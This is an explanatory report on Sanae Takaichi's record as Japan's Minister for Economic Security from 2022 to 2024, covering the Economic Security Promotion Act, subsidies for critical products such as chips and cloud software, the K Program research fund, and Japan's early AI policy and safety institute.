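# Sanae Takaichi as Japan's Minister for Economic Security (2022–2024) and her policy on critical technology

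## The minister's office and the law she inherited

Sanae Takaichi was Japan's Minister of State for Economic Security from 10 August 2022 to 1 October 2024, under Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. Economic security means protecting the nation and its people through economic measures, such as securing supplies and guarding technology. Takaichi had previously been communications minister and had run for the leadership of the governing Liberal Democratic Party in 2021. As well as economic security, she was responsible for science and technology policy, space policy and intellectual property strategy from August 2022, and for the "Cool Japan" strategy from September 2023 (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *TAKAICHI Sanae*). She became prime minister in October 2025.

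Her main task as minister was to implement the Economic Security Promotion Act (the 2022 Act), which parliament had passed on 11 May 2022, three months before she took office. Ministries she did not run handled most of the spending under it, so judging her record requires knowing what the Act contains and who held which powers under it.

### Why Japan passed the Act

The plan for a single law goes back to the Liberal Democratic Party's *Towards an Economic Security Strategy* (2020). Countries had long used sanctions against states that broke international rules, but the party was worried about governments that used trade and supply to force their will on others or to remake the international order in their favour. It pointed to China's stated aim of deepening other countries' dependence on the Chinese market. Japan's 2013 National Security Strategy did not clearly explain how to defend the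 national interest by economic means, and the party asked the government to aim for a law in the 2022 parliamentary session.

Events abroad had a similar effect. In *On the Linkage Between the Economy and Security*, the political scientist Keisuke Iida singles out the American defence law of August 2018, which tightened export controls and the screening of foreign investment and named several Chinese companies as risks. Then the pandemic cut off supplies of medical goods, car parts and electronic components.

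The party based its proposal on two ideas that the government later adopted. One of them, autonomy, means not depending on other countries so heavily that a cut in supply would endanger daily life or the economy. The government briefing slides *On the Promotion of Economic Security* (2023) illustrate the danger with cefazolin, an antibiotic that surgeons use to prevent infection. From March to November 2019, Japanese hospitals could not get steady supplies of it. A single company in China made the raw material for the whole world, a manufacturer in Italy turned it into the bulk drug, and Japan could not quickly replace either supplier.

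Indispensability means holding technologies or products that other countries cannot do without. If every foreign maker of some machine had to buy a component from one Japanese company, a government that broke off trade with Japan would shut down its own country's factories. The party had in mind materials and parts in which Japanese firms already have an overwhelming lead, though it admitted that the right industries are hard to pick in advance and that an important technology may soon become obsolete.

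The Liberal Democratic Party wanted the state to lead on the foundations of daily life, such as energy, food and medicine. For indispensability, it expected companies to do most of the work, while the state helped with standards, patents and preventing leaks.

The briefing slides define economic security as taking the economic measures necessary to secure national interests such as peace, safety and prosperity. One example is paying companies to store fertiliser ingredients so that farmers can still plant if a foreign supplier stops selling. The definition is broad enough to cover almost any industrial policy, which is one reason the conditions attached to each part of the Act matter.

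### The four parts

Two parts of the Act offer money and help, and two impose duties. The starting dates in the table come from *Proposals for the Further Promotion of Economic Security* (2026) by the Expert Council on Economic Security Legislation, the government's panel of outside advisers.

| Part of the 2022 Act | What it does | Subsidy or restriction | Began to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical products | Helps companies secure goods that the country cannot safely go without | Subsidy | September 2022 |
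| Infrastructure | Makes operators of essential services submit important equipment and maintenance contracts for advance screening | Restriction | 17 May 2024 |
| Critical technologies | Funds research and brings officials and researchers together in councils | Subsidy, with secrecy duties for some shared information | September 2022 |
| Secret patents | Keeps sensitive patent applications unpublished and limits filing abroad | Restriction, with compensation for losses | 1 May 2024 |

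The subsidies could start quickly because they are voluntary for companies. The restrictions needed detailed rules, and businesses needed time to prepare. The restrictions also filled larger gaps in Japanese law. Existing statutes were not designed to prevent foreign sabotage through the equipment that utilities buy, and among the G20 countries only Japan, Mexico and Argentina had no system for keeping patent applications secret.

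Parliament limited the restrictions through Article 5, under which officials must weigh the effect on economic activity and go no further than security reasonably requires. This matched the position of Takayuki Kobayashi, the first economic security minister, who told The Japan Times in November 2021 that "the basic principle is that business is free."

### Who decided and who paid

Kobayashi was minister when the Act passed, and he began implementing it. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Minutes of the Expert Council's First Meeting* (2022) record that on 25 July 2022 he opened a discussion of drafts of the basic policy and the first guidelines. The provisions on products and technologies took effect on 1 August. The Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and coordinates policy across ministries, opened its economic security office the same day, according to its *On the Situation Regarding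 the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2022). Takaichi succeeded him as minister nine days later.

Takaichi already knew the law when she became minister. In the Cabinet Secretariat's *Minutes of the Expert Council's Second Meeting* (2022), she recalls putting the party's views to the government when she was the party's policy chief and head of its economic security headquarters. It is hard to tell how far those views shaped the text. Kobayashi, as minister, took the bill through parliament.

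The steps a company follows to seek public money for a battery factory show how the powers are divided. They come from Japanese Law Translation's English text of the statute, the *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security Through Integrated Implementation* (2022).

1. The prime minister drafts a basic policy and guidelines, and the cabinet adopts them. In practice the Cabinet Office does this work, and here Takaichi was in charge.
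2. The cabinet issues an order that makes batteries a "specified critical product", a good whose makers can then apply for support.
3. The minister responsible for the industry writes a policy for that product. For batteries this is the minister at the head of METI, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.
4. The company sends METI a supply plan, which sets out what it will do, for how long and with what funding. The METI minister must consult the prime minister and other ministers concerned before certifying it.
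5. The company reports to METI every year, and METI can withdraw the certificate if the company does not keep to the plan.

Takaichi's office wrote the general rules and had a voice in each decision through the prime minister's right of consultation. It did not certify the factory and could not simply overrule a ministry. Article 3 lets the prime minister ask other ministries for information and make recommendations to them, but not give them orders.

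The budget shows the same division more starkly. The government set aside 1,035.8 billion yen for critical products in its supplementary budget for fiscal 2022. The METI items in the briefing slides add up to 958.2 billion yen, more than nine-tenths of the total. The health ministry had 55.3 billion for antibiotics, the agriculture ministry 16 billion for fertiliser and the transport ministry 6.3 billion for ship parts.

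Other parts of the Act divided authority differently. Each industry's ministry screens infrastructure equipment, while the Cabinet Office examines sensitive patent applications. Takaichi also had a stronger position in the K Program, the government's 500-billion-yen research fund for critical technologies, because she was both economic security minister and science minister, and the holders of those two posts jointly convene the panel that considers which technologies to support. But the education ministry and METI controlled the agencies that paid the researchers.

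The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Joint Ministerial Meeting* (2022) show that Kishida chaired the ministerial council on economic security, with Takaichi and the chief cabinet secretary as his deputies. The government gave the leading role in coordination to the National Security Secretariat, a separate body that supports the National Security Council. Takaichi's officials worked alongside it.

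Takaichi does not automatically deserve the credit or blame for a result under the 2022 Act. If a battery factory opens with a subsidy, METI chose the plan and paid the subsidy, under guidelines that Takaichi's office had drafted. If METI certified the plan after 1 October 2024, she was no longer responsible even for coordination. If a subsidy produces nothing, the cause may be a bad guideline, a bad choice by a ministry or a bad year for the company. Her decisions as prime minister, including her instruction in November 2025 to start work on revising the Act, should also be assessed separately.

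### The basic policy of 30 September 2022

Takaichi took her first large step seven weeks into the job, when the cabinet adopted the basic policy for the whole Act and guidelines for critical products and critical technologies. These documents were unusually important because parliament had left so much to later rules. One member of the expert council compared the 2022 Act to the framework laws common in Japan, whose success depends on whether the plan under them is sound.

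The basic policy starts from a free and open economy and relies on private business for growth. For certain security problems, however, the government is not to rely too much on markets and competition, and needs "greater involvement" through both support and regulation. Jiji Press led with the sentence on greater involvement in *Basic Policy on Economic Security* (2022), published on the day of the decision. In the Cabinet Office's summary, *On Efforts Under the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2022), the government also commits to respecting its trade treaties, checking important industries regularly for weaknesses and strengths, and reporting to parliament on how the four parts are working.

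The guidelines for products set four conditions, and a good must meet all of them:

- People need it to survive, or daily life and industry rely on it widely and have no economically sensible substitute.
- Supply depends too heavily on a few foreign countries or regions, or is likely to do so.
- There is a real likelihood that action from abroad could cut the supply and do grave harm.
- Support under the Act is particularly necessary, for instance because no other programme already deals with the problem.

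Under the guidelines, a technology qualifies as critical if it poses any one of three dangers. Outsiders might misuse the technology itself, they might misuse information that goes into the research, or Japan might come to depend on others for goods and services that use the technology and then lose access to them.

Takaichi seems to have contributed rather little of the policy's substance; she completed Kobayashi's draft and kept it on schedule. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Explanatory Materials* (2022) show that the "greater involvement" sentence was already in the drafts Kobayashi's officials presented in July. The official summary of the adopted policy also matches the July summary almost word for word. The full text may have changed in ways the summary does not show, but the changes that council members discussed in September, after the public had commented, were modest. For example, officials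 had added a line on wider cooperation with allies and like-minded countries, and had dropped wording that treated participants in research councils as having agreed to the rules without being asked.

She also kept it intact when the opposition objected. On 9 September the Constitutional Democratic Party sent her its *Request Concerning the Draft Basic Policy* (2022). The party supported economic security in general, but feared that "greater" involvement would stifle companies' own initiative, and wanted the text to promise only "a certain" involvement. It also complained that the draft never defined economic security, and that limiting restrictions to what is "reasonably necessary" left officials too much discretion. The cabinet adopted the sentence unchanged. I think the complaint about discretion is the stronger one, since officials who want to act will rarely judge their own action unreasonable.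 The four conditions partly answer it, but only for products, where the state is giving out money and can do less harm.

The expert council raised the risks of subsidies at its next meeting, on 6 October. One member warned that, in the hope of public money, companies might hold back investments they would have made anyway, and argued for narrow support with an end date. Others pointed out that some of the most critical suppliers are small firms that may not know how important they are, and so would never apply.

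Takaichi told the same meeting that the policy and guidelines were very important progress because they made the way the law operated more transparent and predictable for businesses. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Minutes of the Expert Council's Third Meeting* (2022) suggest that businesses still had little idea what to expect. One member accepted everything in the officials' paper on choosing products but said industry was groping in the dark about what would happen next. Another said it was hard to comment on the conditions without knowing which goods the government had in mind. Takaichi promised to bring specific goods to the council the following month, and on 20 December the cabinet approved the first list.

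## Critical products: semiconductors and cloud computing

On 20 December 2022, the cabinet approved a list of 11 critical products, including semiconductors and cloud programs, the software that runs cloud computing services. Each had to meet the guidelines' four conditions, which covered importance, foreign dependence, the threat to supply and the need for help under the 2022 Act.

### What the conditions let in

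Officials gave the expert council examples for each condition in *Preparing to Operate the Supply Chain Provisions* (2022). A drug for a grave illness counts as necessary for survival, but a drug for a mild one generally does not. A product judged on wide use instead must reach most of the population or be used in many industries, and it must have no economically sensible substitute.

The condition on dependence also covers future dependence. A product that Japan still makes for itself can qualify if foreign governments are paying their own companies to catch up and Japanese makers are likely to lose their lead. The condition is very flexible because it can rest on a forecast.

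To assess the threat to supply, officials consider past interruptions, export restrictions and whether a government has used the product to put pressure on others. The last condition excludes oil, influenza antivirals, salt and rice because other laws already provide for stockpiling them.

Officials also had to decide how narrowly to name each product. In *Towards Designating Specified Critical Products* (2022), they wanted names that would not reveal which items Japan could least do without. An entry such as "semiconductors" therefore gives little indication of which factories can get help, and the responsible ministry decides that later.

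### Semiconductors, and why TSMC and Rapidus fall outside the Act

Chips easily meet the condition on importance. Early in the pandemic some carmakers cut their chip orders, while demand from 5G networks and data centres kept growing. When car sales recovered, there were not enough chips, and from December 2020 the shortage was worldwide. Officials put Japan's dependence on foreign chips at 79 per cent.

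Nobody caused that shortage on purpose, so it does not show that action from abroad might cut the supply. The subsidies that other governments were offering to bring production home are better evidence. The United States had just approved $52.7 billion over five years, and Chinese central and local funds exceeded 10 trillion yen. A government that has paid for a factory may want domestic customers served first in a crisis. When the expert council discussed the draft list on 16 November 2022, one member asked officials to mention the risk of war as well. According to the *Minutes of the Expert Council's Fourth Meeting* (2022), they answered that they had to be careful about what they published.

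Because of the fourth condition, the 2022 Act covers only part of the chip industry. Officials told the same meeting that an earlier law, passed to promote 5G networks, already provided for advanced logic chips, the processors used in phones and servers. The Act supports "conventional" chips such as microcontrollers, along with chipmaking equipment, materials and raw materials such as helium. One member objected that this mostly strengthened businesses in which Japan was already competitive, when autonomy depended more on the advanced chips it did not make. That is a fair criticism of the Act, but less so of the government's chip policy as a whole, which funded advanced chips separately.

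The two best-known chip projects of the period were funded outside the 2022 Act. In June 2022, before Takaichi took office, METI approved up to 476 billion yen under the 5G law for the first Kumamoto plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make leading-edge chips in Hokkaido, received its funding from METI's research programme for post-5G technology, starting with 70 billion yen in November 2022. Takaichi was in the cabinet during much of this spending, but METI made the decisions.

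### Cloud programs, the harder case

Customers of a cloud service rent computing power and storage in someone else's data centre. Although the software behind the service is not a good in the ordinary sense, Article 7 of the Act expressly counts programs as goods. Much of the economy would stop without this software, and no existing law secured its supply as the petroleum law does for oil.

Officials told the November meeting that Japan relied on the United States for 70 per cent of its cloud services. The United States is Japan's ally, and one council member could not see why cloud programs were on the list when nearly all the services in use were American or Japanese. Officials replied that a cyberattack could cut off a service and that there was a minimum Japan had to protect. They intended to supply only the most important core programs at home.

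This is a weak answer, because an attacker can also bring down a Japanese service. A better argument is that Japan has more control over software written by a Japanese company, because engineers in Japan can repair it and no foreign government can order the company to stop serving its customers. That would justify a small domestic capacity, which is roughly what officials proposed. But it does not show that a cut in supply is likely, which the third condition requires.

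At the October meeting, one member had suggested starting with goods that Japan buys from countries that do not share its values or respect international law. Cloud programs would not have been on the first list under that test.

In the Cabinet Secretariat's *Minutes of the First Supply Chain Panel Meeting* (2022), an expert points out that foreign companies would not simply hand over their core programs and that buying them would be very expensive. METI chose to pay for development in Japan.

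### The 11 products and Takaichi's part in choosing them

Besides chips and cloud programs, the December order named antibiotics, fertiliser, permanent magnets, machine tools and industrial robots, aircraft parts, batteries, natural gas, critical minerals and ship parts. Takaichi told reporters it was "the first step in advancing the resiliency of critical supply chains", as quoted in Nikkei Asia's *Japan Seeks to Break China's Grip on Rare Earths, 10 Other Critical Items* (2022). The headline's focus on China suits magnets and minerals well, but not cloud programs, for which Japan depended on America.

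Officials largely made the choice. Ministries proposed candidates from their own industries, and the Cabinet Office checked them against the conditions. Takaichi had promised to present specific goods to the expert council by November, and her office did so, though her deputy, Tsuyoshi Hoshino, attended the meeting in her place. The cabinet's minutes for 20 December show no discussion of the order, which a deputy chief cabinet secretary introduced in one sentence. Takaichi can take credit for finishing the screening on time, but there is little sign that she put any particular product on the list or kept one off.

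The cabinet extended the list once more while she was minister, through an order that took effect on 2 February 2024. The order added advanced electronic components, meaning capacitors (which store electric charge) and filters (which pick out radio signals in devices such as phones). It also added uranium to the critical minerals. The components illustrate the forward-looking part of the dependence condition. Japanese companies still led in the best ones, but Japan was coming to depend on foreign suppliers for the cheaper ones, and the government feared that it would come to depend on them for the best ones too.

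### From the list to a subsidy

METI issued its policies for eight of the 11 products on 19 January 2023. Each one describes the weak points in the supply chain, sets a target and lists which investments qualify. It also sets out what applicants must promise in return, such as how long they will keep producing and what they will do when supplies run short.

On 14 April 2023, the University of Tokyo became the first applicant to have a supply plan certified, for a cloud project (*On the Direction of Efforts for Specified Critical Products*, 2023).

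Certificate holders must apply separately for grants. For most of METI's products, they apply to NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial technology. For critical minerals and natural gas, they apply to JOGMEC, the state agency for energy and metals. NEDO pays half or a third of the cost from a fund that stood at about 2.17 trillion yen in March 2026, according to the agency's summary of the scheme. The fund is due to run until fiscal 2030, so a factory that falls a few months behind does not lose its grant at the end of the budget year. The Act also offers cheaper loans and help with credit for small firms.

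Once a project is under way, the ministry and the Cabinet Office go through the holder's yearly reports together.

In March 2024 the government added a condition for chips, batteries, electronic components, aircraft parts, and machine tools and robots. Applicants must limit which employees can see their core technology and ask those who leave to sign secrecy pledges. If a company learns that the technology might leak, it must talk to METI before sharing it with a partner or raising output at a foreign plant by more than 10 per cent. Without such a rule, Japan could pay to develop a technology and then end up buying the product from abroad.

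### Paying for AI computing

The cloud category covers hardware as well as software, because METI also supports the computers that developers need to write advanced programs. METI therefore came to fund AI under a law about supply chains. Developers train AI models on large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and few Japanese companies had enough of them to rent out.

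Sakura Internet, a cloud company based in Osaka, was the most prominent recipient. METI certified a plan for up to 6.8 billion yen in June 2023 and another for up to 50.1 billion yen in April 2024. METI made both decisions during Takaichi's term.

The subsidy gave Japan data centres under Japanese management, which researchers and start-ups can use instead of a foreign cloud provider. It did not reduce Japan's dependence on foreign chips, because Sakura bought its GPUs from Nvidia, an American company. If Nvidia stopped deliveries, Sakura could keep running its existing machines but could not add more.

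### Results by 2026

The expert council's 2026 proposals list 16 critical products, 135 certified plans and a budget of about 2.55 trillion yen as of 24 December 2025. Ministries had committed up to 1.44 trillion yen of that budget in aid. By 19 May 2026, the number of plans had risen to 149 and the budget to 2.5643 trillion yen, according to officials' slides in *Further Measures to Strengthen Supply Chains* (2026).

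The cabinet named 12 of the 16 products while Takaichi was minister, and all 149 plans concern those 12. Ministries had certified 65 plans by 2 November 2023, eleven months before she left the post. The other four products (ventilators, drones, satellites and rocket parts) joined the list in December 2025, when she was prime minister.

The council also wrote that at least half of the products were on course. That judgement comes from the Cabinet Secretariat's *Follow-Up on Efforts to Strengthen Supply Chains* (2025), in which officials rated six of the 12 older products as on course.

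| Product | Certified plans, May 2026 | Officials' rating, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud programs | 11 | Enough plans certified to meet the target |
| Antibiotics | 2 | Enough plans certified, but work is late |
| Natural gas | 1 | Enough plans certified to meet the target |
| Permanent magnets | 6 | On course |
| Ship parts | 10 | On course |
| Fertiliser | 12 | On course |
| Semiconductors | 27 | Temporary setback from outside causes |
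| Batteries | 42 | Temporary setback from outside causes |
| Aircraft parts | 18 | Temporary setback from outside causes |
| Machine tools and robots | 6 | Temporary setback from outside causes |
| Critical minerals | 8 | More effort needed |
| Advanced electronic components | 6 | Too early to rate |

The best rating means only that a ministry has approved enough plans. Antibiotics received it even though the work was behind schedule, and the plans won't make hospitals safer until the factories are running.

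The companies' own reports are less encouraging. Of 121 plans, 73 were on time or ahead, 43 were late, and five had no prospect of success and were heading for cancellation. The share on time or ahead fell to 60 per cent, from 88 per cent (65 of 74) a year earlier. Officials changed some of the rating criteria in between, so the comparison is not exact, but the fall is too large to ignore. The reasons given were higher building costs, a shortage of workers, trouble at customers and suppliers, and weak demand. In cloud computing, by contrast, demand grew so fast that some companies brought their plans forward.

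The main problem for chips was that sales of electric cars grew more slowly than expected, and some companies reconsidered their investments. The government wants companies that make chips in Japan to reach combined sales of more than 15 trillion yen by 2030. This target is a poor measure of the 2022 Act because it covers all chip policies together, including the aid for TSMC, and because sales could rise while Japan still imported the chips it most needs. In May 2026 METI relaxed its rules so that smaller projects for microcontrollers and analogue chips can qualify if, among other things, they bring at least 30 per cent of overseas production back to Japan.

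### The economists' objections

Several members of the expert council had expected problems of this sort. At the meeting on 6 October 2022, one warned that companies might delay investment in the hope of a subsidy, and others asked how a subsidised business would survive if world prices fell. Prices of critical minerals have since fallen. This and weaker demand for electric cars have made mines and refineries hard to justify, and officials now doubt that Japan will reach its targets for some minerals.

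Another objection was that aid for the existing supply of a material with no substitute weakens companies' incentive to invent one. But the Act also allows aid for developing substitutes, and METI supports magnets that need less rare earth. For some plans that include research, officials now check the results at set stages.

Members also worried about competition. If the state supports an industry's only producer, newcomers may never get started. The 2025 review counted 36 plans that included small and medium-sized firms, about 30 per cent of the total. That is better than some members had feared, but it is a share of plans, not of money, and small firms are not necessarily newcomers.

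The council had most success with numerical targets. One member wanted figures, such as a higher share of domestic production, because nobody could judge progress without them. By November, the draft policies included numerical targets. For example, METI wants Japan to be able to make 150 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year by 2030. The chip target is also numerical, but it measures sales rather than the share of chips made in Japan.

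The government did much less to meet the request for an end date. NEDO's fund is due to close after fiscal 2030, but the government can extend it. The guidelines allow the cabinet to take a product off the list after "careful" study when the need has shrunk, but they set no date for doing so. By May 2026 the list had grown from 11 products to 16, and none had been removed. The revised Act of June 2026 requires the government to evaluate the policy from time to time, which may help.

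Nobody has yet shown how much of the investment would have happened without the aid. The 121 plans involve about 4 trillion yen of spending, far more than the aid, so companies are risking a lot of their own money. This doesn't show that the aid caused the investment, because a company that had already decided to build a factory would also put in its own money and could still apply for the subsidy. Officials could learn more by comparing successful applicants with similar firms whose applications were rejected, but the 2025 review did not do this.

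One expert on the panel had the opposite worry, that the state was leaving too much to companies. Firms invest when they expect a profit, but security may require a factory that will never be profitable. The expert suggested that the government might have to buy goods itself. In February 2025, after Takaichi had left the post, the cabinet adopted an order that lets the state own a factory and pay a private company to run it if the market cannot secure a critical product.

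## Critical technologies and AI: research funding and the first steps towards rules

The 2022 Act's supply plans mostly help companies make existing goods, but the Act also supports research into technologies that may not reach the market for years. Takaichi was also science minister, which gave her more influence over this research and made her responsible for the Cabinet Office's work on AI, most of which took place outside the Act.

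### What makes a technology critical

Under Article 61, a specified critical technology is an advanced technology that could become critical to people's future lives and to the economy. It must also pose at least one of the three dangers in the guidelines, illustrated here with invented examples. The first is misuse of the technology itself. For instance, a hostile army could use a drone that navigates without satellite signals. The second is misuse of research data. An attacker could exploit data on power stations' weak points that researchers collected while building defences for them. The third is dependence, for example if Japanese ships came to rely on a foreign satellite service whose owner could switch it off.

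This test is looser than the four conditions for products, since a technology only has to be one that "could become" important, and one danger is enough. The cabinet names each product by order, but Japanese Law Translation's text of the Act contains no such step for technologies. Instead, under Article 63, the prime minister designates the fund that pays for the research.

The guidelines of September 2022 list 20 fields of technology for the government to study. One is AI and machine learning, and another is microprocessors and semiconductors. A technology is not critical just because it belongs to one of these fields. For example, an AI program that takes restaurant bookings would hardly meet the definition in Article 61.

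Semiconductors can fall under both the supply and research parts of the Act, and one company could apply under both. A company that wants to expand a microcontroller factory sends METI a supply plan and promises to keep producing. A laboratory working on circuits finer than today's factories can make would apply for research funding and discuss its findings with officials. AI also falls under both parts. METI subsidised computing for AI developers as part of cloud programs, while research on protecting AI systems from attack counts as critical technology.

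### How the K Program pays for research

The government had provided half of the K Program's 500 billion yen before Takaichi took office and added the other half in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2022. A project goes through four steps:

1. The government adopts a research vision, which names the technologies it wants to support. The expert panel that Takaichi jointly convened discusses the candidates, and ministers decide.
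2. The education ministry or METI works with the Cabinet Office on a plan for each technology, with goals and a budget.
3. A funding agency invites proposals and chooses among them. The education ministry's agency is the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), and METI's is NEDO.
4. Officials and researchers form a council, which follows the work and discusses how to use the results.

Takaichi's influence was greatest at the first step. In September 2022 the government adopted a vision that listed 27 technologies, including security for AI systems. A second vision, adopted in August 2023, added 23 more, including chipmaking processes and the analysis of disinformation.

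The council is the unusual part. Suppose a team is developing an underwater drone that the coast guard might want to use. The team needs to know how deep the drone must dive and what it must detect, but the coast guard may not want outsiders to know this. The Act therefore forbids anyone who works on a council from disclosing or misusing its secrets without good reason. The expert council's 2026 proposals compare this duty to the one that binds national civil servants.

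In return, researchers give up some control over publishing, which their careers depend on, because the council also discusses how to handle their results. The Act protects them somewhat in ordinary research councils, which a minister can set up only with the consent of a representative of the research and which other researchers join only if they agree. For a designated fund such as the K Program's, however, the Act requires a council, so a team that wants the money has to accept one.

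The prime minister jointly organises the K Program's councils, so in practice the Cabinet Office's economic security officials help run them and encourage other ministries to take part. This gave Takaichi's staff a continuing role after the money was paid out, which they had only to a limited extent with supply plans.

In July 2024, NEDO chose Fujitsu to lead one of the program's projects, on detecting and analysing disinformation. JST's part of the program includes research on AI security and on finer chipmaking processes. The government supported efforts to build a Japanese rival to ChatGPT mainly through METI's subsidies for computing and model development, rather than through this program.

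By 31 December 2025, the K Program covered 51 technologies, 50 of them from the two visions adopted during Takaichi's term. The agencies had accepted 121 proposals, and 34 councils were at work. She cannot be credited to the same extent with the proposals and councils, because those totals include the 15 months after she left office. All these figures measure activity, not whether a company or ministry uses the researchers' results.

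The expert council found the rules for designating funds too narrow. Only funds at five research agencies qualify, and each fund must be entirely for critical technologies. Two more agencies have gained the power to set up research funds since 2022, but the prime minister cannot designate their funds. In January 2026 the council recommended opening the system to other funds, including those that spend only part of their money on critical technologies.

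### Who was in charge of AI

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the Kishida government set up the AI Strategy Council, a panel of eight outside experts led by Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. Ministers usually opened its meetings with short speeches, and the experts then discussed the government's plans.

Takaichi attended the AI Strategy Council as science minister, but she did not lead AI policy alone. The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the AI Strategy Council's First Meeting* (2023) show that Kishida assigned a team under his adviser Hideki Murai to coordinate the ministries. METI paid for computing and model development. The internal affairs ministry led the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries negotiated common principles for advanced AI, and the education ministry dealt with schools and copyright. Takaichi's officials at the Cabinet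 Office prepared many of the council's papers, so her office had a say in almost all AI policy, though it had final control over little of it.

One of the eight experts was Kunihiro Tanaka, the president of Sakura Internet, the cloud company that METI subsidised. His company stood to gain from the council's advice on computing power, though other members also wanted more computing power.

### Her case for AI made in Japan

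Takaichi gave her fullest argument for Japanese AI research in a written statement to the first meeting, on 11 May 2023. She wrote that so many industries would use AI that, if its research was weak, Japan could lose its competitiveness in all of them and might also become less secure. She thought foreign developers were ahead because they had quickly decided to invest heavily in an unproven technology, which got them the best people, large computers and data, and not because Japanese research was poor.

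She also wanted to keep AI from becoming a "black box", a system whose workings its users cannot inspect. She suggested research on AI that learns from less data, shows its sources and does not give inaccurate information. These were sensible aims for a country with fewer computers than the United States, though she did not say who should pay for the research or when it should be finished.

At the second meeting, on 26 May, she offered to help with Japanese-made generative AI through both of her posts. The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the AI Strategy Council's Second Meeting* (2023) record no specific proposal. The experts gave more detailed reasons for wanting Japanese models. One pointed out that every ChatGPT subscription sent 20 dollars a month abroad. Another had argued on 11 May that people who have never built a large model will write poor safety rules for it, because they can only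 watch it from outside. That expert wanted Japan to build a model at least as large as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which has about 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), but accepted that companies could build good services on foreign models in the short term.

Her later remarks on computing mostly announced funding. The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the AI Strategy Council's Fifth Meeting* (2023) record her reporting on 8 September 2023 that ministries were asking for more than 160 billion yen for AI in the next year's budget, 40 per cent more than the year before. On 21 December she told the council that a supplementary budget had provided about 300 billion yen. Both totals cover the whole government, and her speeches do not show that she obtained the money. The METI minister had already promised on 11 May to expand public computing for AI.

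The effort did not close the gap. In the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the AI Strategy Council's Ninth Meeting* (2024), Murai recalls Matsuo's estimate that Japan had gone from losing 20 to 80 to losing 30 to 70. Murai said the country's ability to develop AI was still insufficient. On 2 August 2024 Matsuo was more optimistic, telling the council that some Japanese models now beat American products in Japanese.

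### Public data for training AI

AI developers also need text and other data to train their models, and the government owns a great deal of it. On 7 November 2023, the Cabinet Office presented an action plan for giving AI developers access to data held by ministries and national research institutes. When she introduced the plan, Takaichi stressed the importance of using this high-quality data.

The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the AI Strategy Council's Sixth Meeting* (2023) suggest that the obstacles were often mundane. One expert mentioned PDF files that computers could not easily read, and data that was ready for use but required so much paperwork that nobody applied for it. The expert said a simple online form would cost almost nothing. Another pointed out that private companies also had large amounts of unused data, which the plan did not cover.

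Her office wrote the plan, but other ministries owned most of the data. The best-known offer of data came from the internal affairs ministry, whose research institute, NICT, prepared a large collection of Japanese text for developers.

### Guidelines for AI businesses

Before 2023, the internal affairs ministry and METI had separate AI guidelines. At the AI Strategy Council's third meeting, on 26 June 2023, Takaichi asked them to update these for generative AI and, if possible, merge them, so that developers, providers and users of AI could find everything in one place. The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the AI Strategy Council's Third Meeting* (2023) show that the two ministries were already working on a unified text, according to a METI representative at the meeting.

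The ministries presented a draft in December 2023 and then asked for public comments. Their expert panels reviewed the responses on 14 March 2024, according to the agenda in METI's *Joint Meeting on the AI Guidelines for Business* (2024). The AI Strategy Council approved version 1.0 on 19 April without meeting in person, according to the minutes of its eighth meeting. The ministries published it the same day, with a checklist and hypothetical cases to help companies apply it.

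Because the guidelines are voluntary, they are easy to update. In February 2026, METI's guidelines panel was discussing additions on AI agents, which carry out tasks without a person approving each step. One suggestion was to run agents in a separate computing environment with as few permissions as possible, so that a mistake does less damage.

The weakness of the guidelines is that companies can ignore them. An expert who had explained them to foreign companies said in August 2024 that those companies lost interest once they heard there were no penalties, but thought that the major companies did comply. During Takaichi's term, the Cabinet Office had begun to study this problem by looking at how finance, transport, medicine and other important fields ensured that companies followed guidelines.

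### The AI Safety Institute

Kishida announced the AI Safety Institute at a meeting of the AI Strategy Council on 21 December 2023, after Britain and the United States had set up similar bodies. Takaichi also spoke at the meeting but did not mention the institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the AI Strategy Council's Seventh Meeting* (2023). The institute opened on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI. Its job was to study AI safety and develop standards and methods for testing it.

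Takaichi's role was to win support for the AI Safety Institute from the rest of the government. The Cabinet Office set up a liaison group of ministries and research institutes, and she opened its first meeting on 29 February. According to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the AI Safety Institute Liaison Meeting* (2024), she told them that the institute could not produce good results without their help and asked them for staff as well as knowledge. The institute needed this help, and even its first director, Akiko Murakami, also had a job at the insurer Sompo Japan.

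The institute was still short of capacity long after Takaichi left the post. In *Urgent Proposals on Strengthening the AI Safety Institute* (December 2025), a panel of the Liberal Democratic Party, which Takaichi by then led as prime minister, called for the institute to be drastically expanded. The panel wanted the world's leading developers to commission the institute to test their most advanced models before release. It expected the institute to rely on other organisations at first while building up its own ability to test models.

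### The study group on an AI law

By the spring of 2024, other governments were passing laws on AI. On 22 May, the day after the European Union gave final approval to its AI Act, Takaichi asked the council to discuss a Cabinet Office paper on how Japan might regulate the technology. One expert summarised the paper as proposing that Japan use voluntary rules as far as possible and consider legal limits for high-risk AI. The experts supported it, though one said people would keep misunderstanding each other until someone defined "high-risk".

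A study group of 14 experts, again under Matsuo, took up the question on 2 August 2024. Takaichi opened its first meeting, held jointly with the AI Strategy Council. She said Japan had so far responded flexibly through guidelines but now had to consider whether it needed legislation. She mentioned surveys in which many people in Japan and elsewhere wanted some regulation of AI. She does not say in the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Joint Meeting on AI Legislation* (2024) whether she wants a law herself.

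Kishida set the direction at the end of the meeting with four principles:

- The rules should address risks, according to their size, and still encourage innovation.
- They should be flexible enough to keep up with technology and business.
- They should be compatible with international rules.
- The government should buy and use AI properly itself.

The experts disagreed about how far a law should go. One proposed that developers of AI models should report regularly on how they manage risk and tell the government about serious incidents, and that existing laws and guidelines should cover everyone else. Another warned that rules stricter than America's would remove the reason to develop AI in Japan. Others wanted a modest law soon, so that the government could expand it if an unexpected danger appeared.

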